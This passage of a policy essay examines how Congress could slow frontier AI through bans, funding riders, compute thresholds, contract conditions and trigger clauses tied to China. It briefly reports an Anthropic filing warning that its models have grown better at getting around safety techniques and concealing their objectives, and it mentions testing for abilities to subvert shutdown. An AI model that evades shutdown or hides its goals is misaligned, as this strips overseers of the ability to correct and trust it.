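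Their objection raises the hardest question about the bill, because a pause by American companies alone could give China the lead without preventing superintelligence. The sponsors would respond by making international agreements and export controls part of American policy, and Sanders urged Trump to negotiate limits with China's president, Xi Jinping. But the pause would not depend on those talks succeeding. The anti-satellite ban of the 1980s was easier to defend because the Soviet Union had already stopped testing.

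That same week, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The Associated Press, in a report published by Fortune, gave the bill "long odds" in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. Bills not enacted by then lapse, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. The superintelligence ban still looks unlikely to pass before 2029. It would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Its milder parts, such as government testing of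 advanced models, have a better chance, especially if supporters can attach them to a bill that Congress has to pass.

### Using federal money to stop state laws

Congress has also considered using its control of the budget to prevent limits on AI. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's budget reconciliation bill by 215 votes to 214. One provision would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Supporters argued that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies. Opponents replied that Congress had no federal rules to replace them.

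That version was a direct ban on enforcement with little effect on the budget, so it was open to challenge under the Senate's reconciliation rules. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, replaced the ban with a condition on grants. States that wanted money from the government's $42 billion broadband programme would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. After the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, raised concerns, Cruz tied the condition to $500 million in new money. Critics said the revised wording could still put the older grants at risk.

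The change also made the condition easier to defend under the Supreme Court's 2012 Medicaid ruling against coercing states, because a state could turn down a share of $500 million much more easily than broadband grants it had spent years planning to use.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions for laws such as those protecting children online, then abandoned the deal. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the provision. Fewer senators opposed the halt than voted to remove it, because many Republicans had been willing to accept it until the compromise collapsed, and few wanted to be on the losing side of a vote about children's safety. Still, the provision failed even though Republicans badly wanted to pass the bill containing it, so attaching a policy to essential legislation does not guarantee its survival.

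Republican leaders tried again that autumn to halt state AI laws through the fiscal 2026 defence bill, but the final text left the halt out. On 11 December 2025 Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with listed laws would lose access to the broadband funds left over after paying for network construction, as far as federal law allowed. Agencies also had to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.

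An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and a president generally needs authority from Congress to add conditions to grants. The order therefore has a weaker legal basis than the provision the Senate removed. A state legislature might still drop a bill to avoid losing grant money while the courts decide.

In June 2026 a bipartisan group in the House proposed a draft law that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). The draft covers state laws on AI development (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026), so it is both narrower and shorter than the 2025 proposal. It would override state law directly, which the Constitution allows Congress to do when it regulates interstate commerce, so a state could not avoid it by refusing a grant.

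States have meanwhile kept regulating AI. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies.

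## Could a funding ban slow AI that companies pay for?

A ban on federal money would do little to slow American AI development, because companies pay for nearly all of it. Congress would have more influence if it put conditions on federal contracts or required companies to get approval before training large models. A ban on the activity itself, like those Senator Sanders has proposed, would bind companies directly but would also give them a strong reason to move the work abroad.

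### Who pays

Five American companies planned to invest as much as $828 billion in 2026, much of it in data centres and chips for AI, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The federal government requested just over $2.8 billion for AI research for fiscal 2026, according to the *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (National Science and Technology Council, 2026).

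| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Amazon, planned investment in 2026 | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google), planned | Up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft, planned | About $170 billion |
| Meta, planned | Up to $145 billion |
| SpaceX, which includes the AI company xAI, planned | Up to $88 billion |
| All federal research and development, requested for fiscal 2026 | $181.4 billion |
| Federal AI research, estimated for fiscal 2025 | About $4.2 billion |
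| Federal AI research, requested for fiscal 2026 | $2.8 billion |

Amazon alone planned to invest more than the president requested for all federal research and development, as totaled by the Congressional Research Service. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, they spend as much in about 30 hours as the government requests for AI research in a year.

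The comparison is rough because the company figures include some buildings and equipment that have little to do with AI, while the federal figure covers research but not most purchases. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $4.2 billion for its own AI infrastructure, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure*. The Energy Department's 2027 request includes $1.2 billion for AI, some of it for seven supercomputers at two national laboratories, according to GovExec (2026). The White House has also pledged $5 billion for AI in science, to come from several agencies' budgets, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026). Adding all of these to the research request, and ignoring overlaps and the different years, gives about $13 billion, less than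 2 percent of what the five companies planned to invest.

Unlike AI that companies pay for, nuclear testing depended on government money. Only the government conducted American tests in 1992, so a limit on its spending could stop all of them. A funding ban could also have hurt AI in the early 1970s, when the Pentagon supplied much of the field's money.

Private investors now have more power over the pace of AI than the committees that write federal budgets. Four of the five companies spent more on buildings, equipment and other investments in the third quarter than their operations brought in, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, and some are borrowing to cover the difference. On 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because investors worried about this spending. If lenders lost confidence, construction could slow far more than it would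 under any rider.

### A model rider

Suppose Congress added this sentence to a yearly spending bill:

*None of the funds made available by this or any other Act, or otherwise made available to any agency, may be used to train an artificial intelligence model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or to buy or use such a model, except to test its safety.*

An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI used the same threshold, 10²⁶ operations, to decide which companies had to report their training to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

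The rider would apply to federal laboratories, agencies that buy AI models, and researchers spending federal grants. The words "or otherwise made available" matter because the Pentagon's $4.2 billion request relies entirely on reconciliation money, which a rider limited to "this Act" would not cover. Even with those words, the rider would not apply to a company that trains a model with its own revenue or a university that uses a private donation.

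The rider would also clash with the president's policy. According to Basumallik and colleagues, Trump ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies in June 2026 to review their buying rules within 120 days so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers.

A limit on computing is easier to apply than a ban on "superintelligence" or on research that "could lead to" a weapon, because an engineer can calculate the total operations by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each performs per second, and the training time in seconds. If 10,000 chips each sustain 10¹⁵ operations per second, they reach 10²⁶ operations in 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. With 100,000 such chips, the training would take less than 12 days.

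Developers could avoid the limit by stopping training just below it. They could also train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, a method called distillation, and count only the smaller model's training. Or they could make a model trained below the limit more capable by giving it more computing time for each question. The drafters would have to decide whether the limit covers each of these practices.

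The limit would also weaken with time. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that pace continued for three years, developers could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today with about 4 × 10²⁴, which is about 23 times less computing and well under the limit.

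Another problem is that a ban on buying AI models would not cover gifts. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to federal agencies for $1, and a company could charge nothing. The model rider also bars spending money to "use" the AI model, which would cover the salaries of employees who work with it.

Congress would probably find this rider harder to renew than the embryo rider, because every department would notice losing its best software and ask for an exception, while few voters notice what the embryo rider prevents. If Congress kept the same computing threshold each year, the rider might soon cover AI built into ordinary office programs as companies added larger models to them. Drafters could let an agency adjust the threshold, but House rules do not allow a simple spending limitation to give officials new duties. The rider might already break those rules by requiring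 officials to find out how much computing went into each product, though the House usually waives such objections.

Federal purchases leave records that inspectors general and the GAO could check for violations. Competitors would also help, since a company that loses a federal contract can protest to the GAO, and one selling a smaller model would have good reason to argue that the winner's model was too large. But developers often keep their training totals secret, and an agency might not know that a consulting firm had used a banned model to write its report. Purchases by intelligence agencies would be even harder to check, as the secret parts of Total Information Awareness were.

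A funding ban would push very little AI work out of the government, because most of it is already done elsewhere. Federal scientists would have to use weaker tools, and agencies would know less about the most capable systems. The model rider exempts safety testing because a ban could otherwise stop the government from measuring the danger it is meant to reduce. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose staff test AI models, requested only $47.8 million for AI in fiscal 2026.

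### The same limit as a conduct ban

If Congress made it illegal for anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, whoever paid, the ban would immediately affect leading companies, which have already passed that total. A ban on training "in the United States" would still let American companies train models in data centres abroad. Congress could instead apply the law to American companies wherever they operate, as it does to American investors with its limits on investment in Chinese AI.

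Companies could get around the threshold in the same ways, but they would try harder to do so. A conduct ban with prison terms also has to be clear, because courts can strike down criminal laws too vague for people to know what they forbid. That is a reason to use a numerical threshold rather than the broad definitions in the superintelligence bill.

A conduct ban would need no yearly renewal, and repeal would usually require 60 votes in the Senate. But its opponents would be rich and know how much the ban cost them. Millions of voters might join them, because a few technology companies make up a large share of the American stock market. If shares fell after the ban took effect, savers would notice the loss as directly as drivers noticed high petrol prices in 2008, when the offshore drilling ban ended.

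Inspectors could find the largest training sites, which need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. From the outside, though, a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions. To tell them apart, the government would need records from the chips or the cloud companies, inspectors on site, or employees willing to report violations. The department that Sanders and Casar propose would also have to look for dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands.

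Counting computation may be easier than checking for such abilities. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warns that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company says it may become less able to measure how well its models follow their intended aims as a result. An agency would probably know less about a model than its developer does.

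A conduct ban could push work to other countries. The stem-cell evidence suggests that such bans can greatly reduce research at home while scientists elsewhere continue it. If an AI ban is meant to prevent a dangerous system from existing anywhere, cutting American output would not be enough by itself.

The executive branch can quickly restrict a private model without spending money on it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled them for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department later lifted the restrictions. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that orders like this have a "chilling effect" on research and may push foreign customers towards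 AI from their own countries. The order stopped people from using two finished models but did not stop Anthropic from training new ones.

### Can federal contracts bind private companies?

Congress can also influence private work through government purchasing. Section 889 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2019 bars agencies from buying certain equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecommunications companies. It also bars them from contracting with any company that uses such equipment as a substantial or essential part of any system, even in business unrelated to the contract. A company that sells office furniture to the government therefore has to check its own phone network. Huawei sued, but a federal judge in Texas upheld the law in 2020, reasoning that companies have no constitutional right to federal contracts.

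Congress took a narrower approach to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Section 1532 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act bars the Pentagon from using or buying AI from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, or China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The ban also covers AI from companies on certain government lists or under foreign influence, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. The defense secretary can grant case-by-case waivers for purposes such as scientific research, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

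According to the law firm Freshfields, the ban applies to contractors only when they use the AI to perform contracts with defence or intelligence agencies. A contractor could still use DeepSeek in an unrelated part of its business, which it could not do with Huawei equipment under section 889.

If Congress wanted to slow American AI through contracts, section 889 would be the stronger precedent. A similar law could forbid agencies to contract with any company that trains a model above the threshold, even with its own money. But the government depends on those companies. Most American contractors could replace Huawei's equipment with a competitor's, while agencies that cut off Amazon, Google and Microsoft at once would lose much of their cloud computing and office software. The companies would know this, so they might not believe the threat.

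The money at stake is also small for the largest companies. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a joint cloud contract worth up to $9 billion in total through 2028. Microsoft alone earned nearly $134 billion in profit in its latest fiscal year, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, so even the whole $9 billion would be less than its average monthly profit. These companies have other federal contracts, but their spending plans depend mainly on private customers and investors.

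In February 2026, during the dispute over Anthropic's safeguards, Trump ordered all agencies to stop using the company's models. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that defence contractors would have to end all commercial ties with the company. Most legal experts said the law did not support Hegseth's claim, according to another report by Fortune (2026), and Anthropic said the formal label applied only to work on defence contracts.

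Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said in court filings that hundreds of millions of dollars of the company's 2026 revenue might be at risk from Pentagon work alone. If many private customers adopted the broadest reading, the loss could be "multiple billions", as quoted in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. The Pentagon revenue at risk was therefore less than 6 percent of that quarter's revenue, and a much smaller share of the year's.

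Anthropic did not give in, kept releasing models, and sued. In August a federal trial court largely agreed that the government had retaliated unlawfully and violated the company's freedom of speech, Nolan reported. In September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain label, and Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider. The case is an imperfect test, because the government was trying to punish the company for keeping its safeguards, not to slow its research. But it suggests that federal contracts alone give Congress modest leverage over a company with many other customers. Most of the threat to Anthropic came from private customers' fear of what the government might do to them.

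### Land, power and permission

In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four federal sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, where it would invite companies to build AI data centres and power plants. Congress could bar the department from leasing that land, much as it once blocked offshore drilling. But offshore drillers generally need a government lease, while AI companies can build on private land, so losing the four sites might delay some projects but would not stop the industry.

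Electricity may be a stronger constraint. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power from a reactor that its owner planned to restart at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to approve such restarts, so Congress could forbid the commission to spend money on reactors that serve data centres. Companies could use gas, solar power or existing supplies instead, at a higher cost or after a longer wait.

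Companies also work with government laboratories. Anthropic, for example, has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration to test whether its models reveal dangerous information about nuclear weapons. Ending this testing would hardly slow the company, but it would remove a useful safety check.

Approval is the most powerful of these tools. The embryo-editing rider can stop private trials only because they need the FDA's permission. Companies do not need any federal agency's approval to train or release a general-purpose AI model, so a similar rider would have no applications to block. If Congress required approval, a later Congress could halt new models with a rider that kept the agency from processing applications. The approval law would itself ban companies from acting without permission, and it would be harder to pass than the rider.

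### A trigger tied to a rival's AI

Many people who fear advanced AI also fear that China would pull ahead if the United States stopped. One possible answer is a trigger clause like the one in the 1992 nuclear testing law. An AI version might end the limit on American companies if a foreign developer trained a model above the same threshold.

The drafters of an AI clause would have to choose whose actions could end the ban. The 1992 clause referred to "a foreign state", but companies train most advanced models, so the new one would have to include them. If it covered every country, a start-up in France or the Gulf could end the American ban, as India's nuclear tests ended the testing ban in 1998. If it covered only China, a Chinese company might train its model in a third country without triggering it. The clause would also need a start date, because otherwise a foreign model that already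 exceeded the threshold could end the ban on its first day.

A training run is harder to verify than a nuclear explosion, which shakes the ground and may leave radioactive traces. Training mainly uses electricity and gives off heat, as other computing does. Intelligence agencies might find a large data centre by satellite without knowing what its chips were doing. The clearest public sign of training is the model's release, which may come months later or not at all. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, publish their models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Outsiders can then measure a model's size and test its abilities, but can only estimate how much computing its developer used.

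Someone would have to decide whether the event had happened. The anti-satellite bans of the 1980s left that to the president, while the 1992 clause needed no official finding. If the clause were automatic and the event uncertain, a company on trial for illegal training could argue that a Chinese model had already ended the ban, and the government might need secret intelligence to prove otherwise. Certification by the president would avoid this, but a president who wanted to win the AI race could certify the event on weak evidence. Congress could require a public report and a vote before the ban ended, as Representative Horsford's draft on nuclear testing would.

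The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal enough to weaken the inspected country. An inspector who checked Chinese training runs might learn valuable details about Chinese models, and American companies would worry that Chinese inspectors could do the same to them.

A trigger clause can still help a ban by reassuring lawmakers that the country will not stay bound while a rival moves ahead. It also gives a rival that is behind a reason to stop, if it believes the United States would win a renewed race. The Soviet Union had a similar reason to keep its pause on anti-satellite tests. This incentive weakens if the rival thinks it can do the banned work in secret, which is the main reason verification matters.

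The greater danger is that if the clause ended the ban, AI training would probably not stay stopped for long. Nuclear testing stayed stopped after its ban lapsed, partly because restarting it would be slow and bring little benefit. AI companies, however, would still have their data centres, staff and designs, so they could start training within days, and they would expect large profits from doing so.

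A better trigger might raise the limit instead of removing it. If China demonstrated a model trained with five times the permitted computing, American companies could train up to that level but no further. The United States could match China without returning to an open race. The clause would still depend on good estimates of the computing used, but an error would do less damage.

### Is restraint possible for a technology like this?

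Some researchers think people underestimate how often societies hold back from building technologies. *Paths Untaken* (2022), by Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI law and governance, argues for studying this history. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has collected cases of technologies that people had good reasons to pursue but did not. *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), by its founder, Katja Grace, cites human cloning, the deliberate cooling of the climate, and vaccines against group A streptococcus, a common bacterium. American rules blocked human trials of those vaccines for decades. These cases count against the claim that someone always builds a profitable or useful technology.

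Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts argues in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023) that a long halt in AI would not require a totalitarian government, because bans and heavy regulation have stopped progress in single industries while the rest of society moved on. American nuclear power partly supports this. Utilities ordered almost no new reactors for about three decades after the late 1970s, although high costs and slower growth in demand contributed as much as regulation did.

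Sceptics reply that these cases are poor precedents for AI. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than like a weapon. Governments can ban one use of such a technology, but they rarely give up the technology itself.

*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, explains why some technologies are harder to control by agreement. If military uses are hard to tell from civilian ones, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is also spread throughout the economy and the armed forces, close inspection exposes many other secrets. AI has both problems. Nuclear tests had them to a lesser degree, because nobody could mistake a test for ordinary business and tests took place at remote sites.

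The sceptics are right about AI in general, but their argument is weaker for the largest training runs, which only a few companies can afford and which depend on chips from a handful of manufacturers. A limit on those runs would not affect most uses of AI, just as the embryo-editing rider does not affect most of medicine. Maas drew modest lessons from nuclear weapons in an earlier article, *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019). He argued that shared norms can slow the spread of a weapon and that organized groups of experts can help bring about agreements, but that accidents would remain likely even under rules requiring human control.

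In many of the optimists' cases, there was also no large industry already earning money from the technology. Nobody had built a business on cloning people when governments banned it. Offshore drilling is a better test because oil companies were rich and wanted to drill. Congress kept them out of much of the coast for 27 years, which it could do because the government controlled the seabed. AI companies, by contrast, own or rent most of what they need, and several banks, including Bank of America, expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027.
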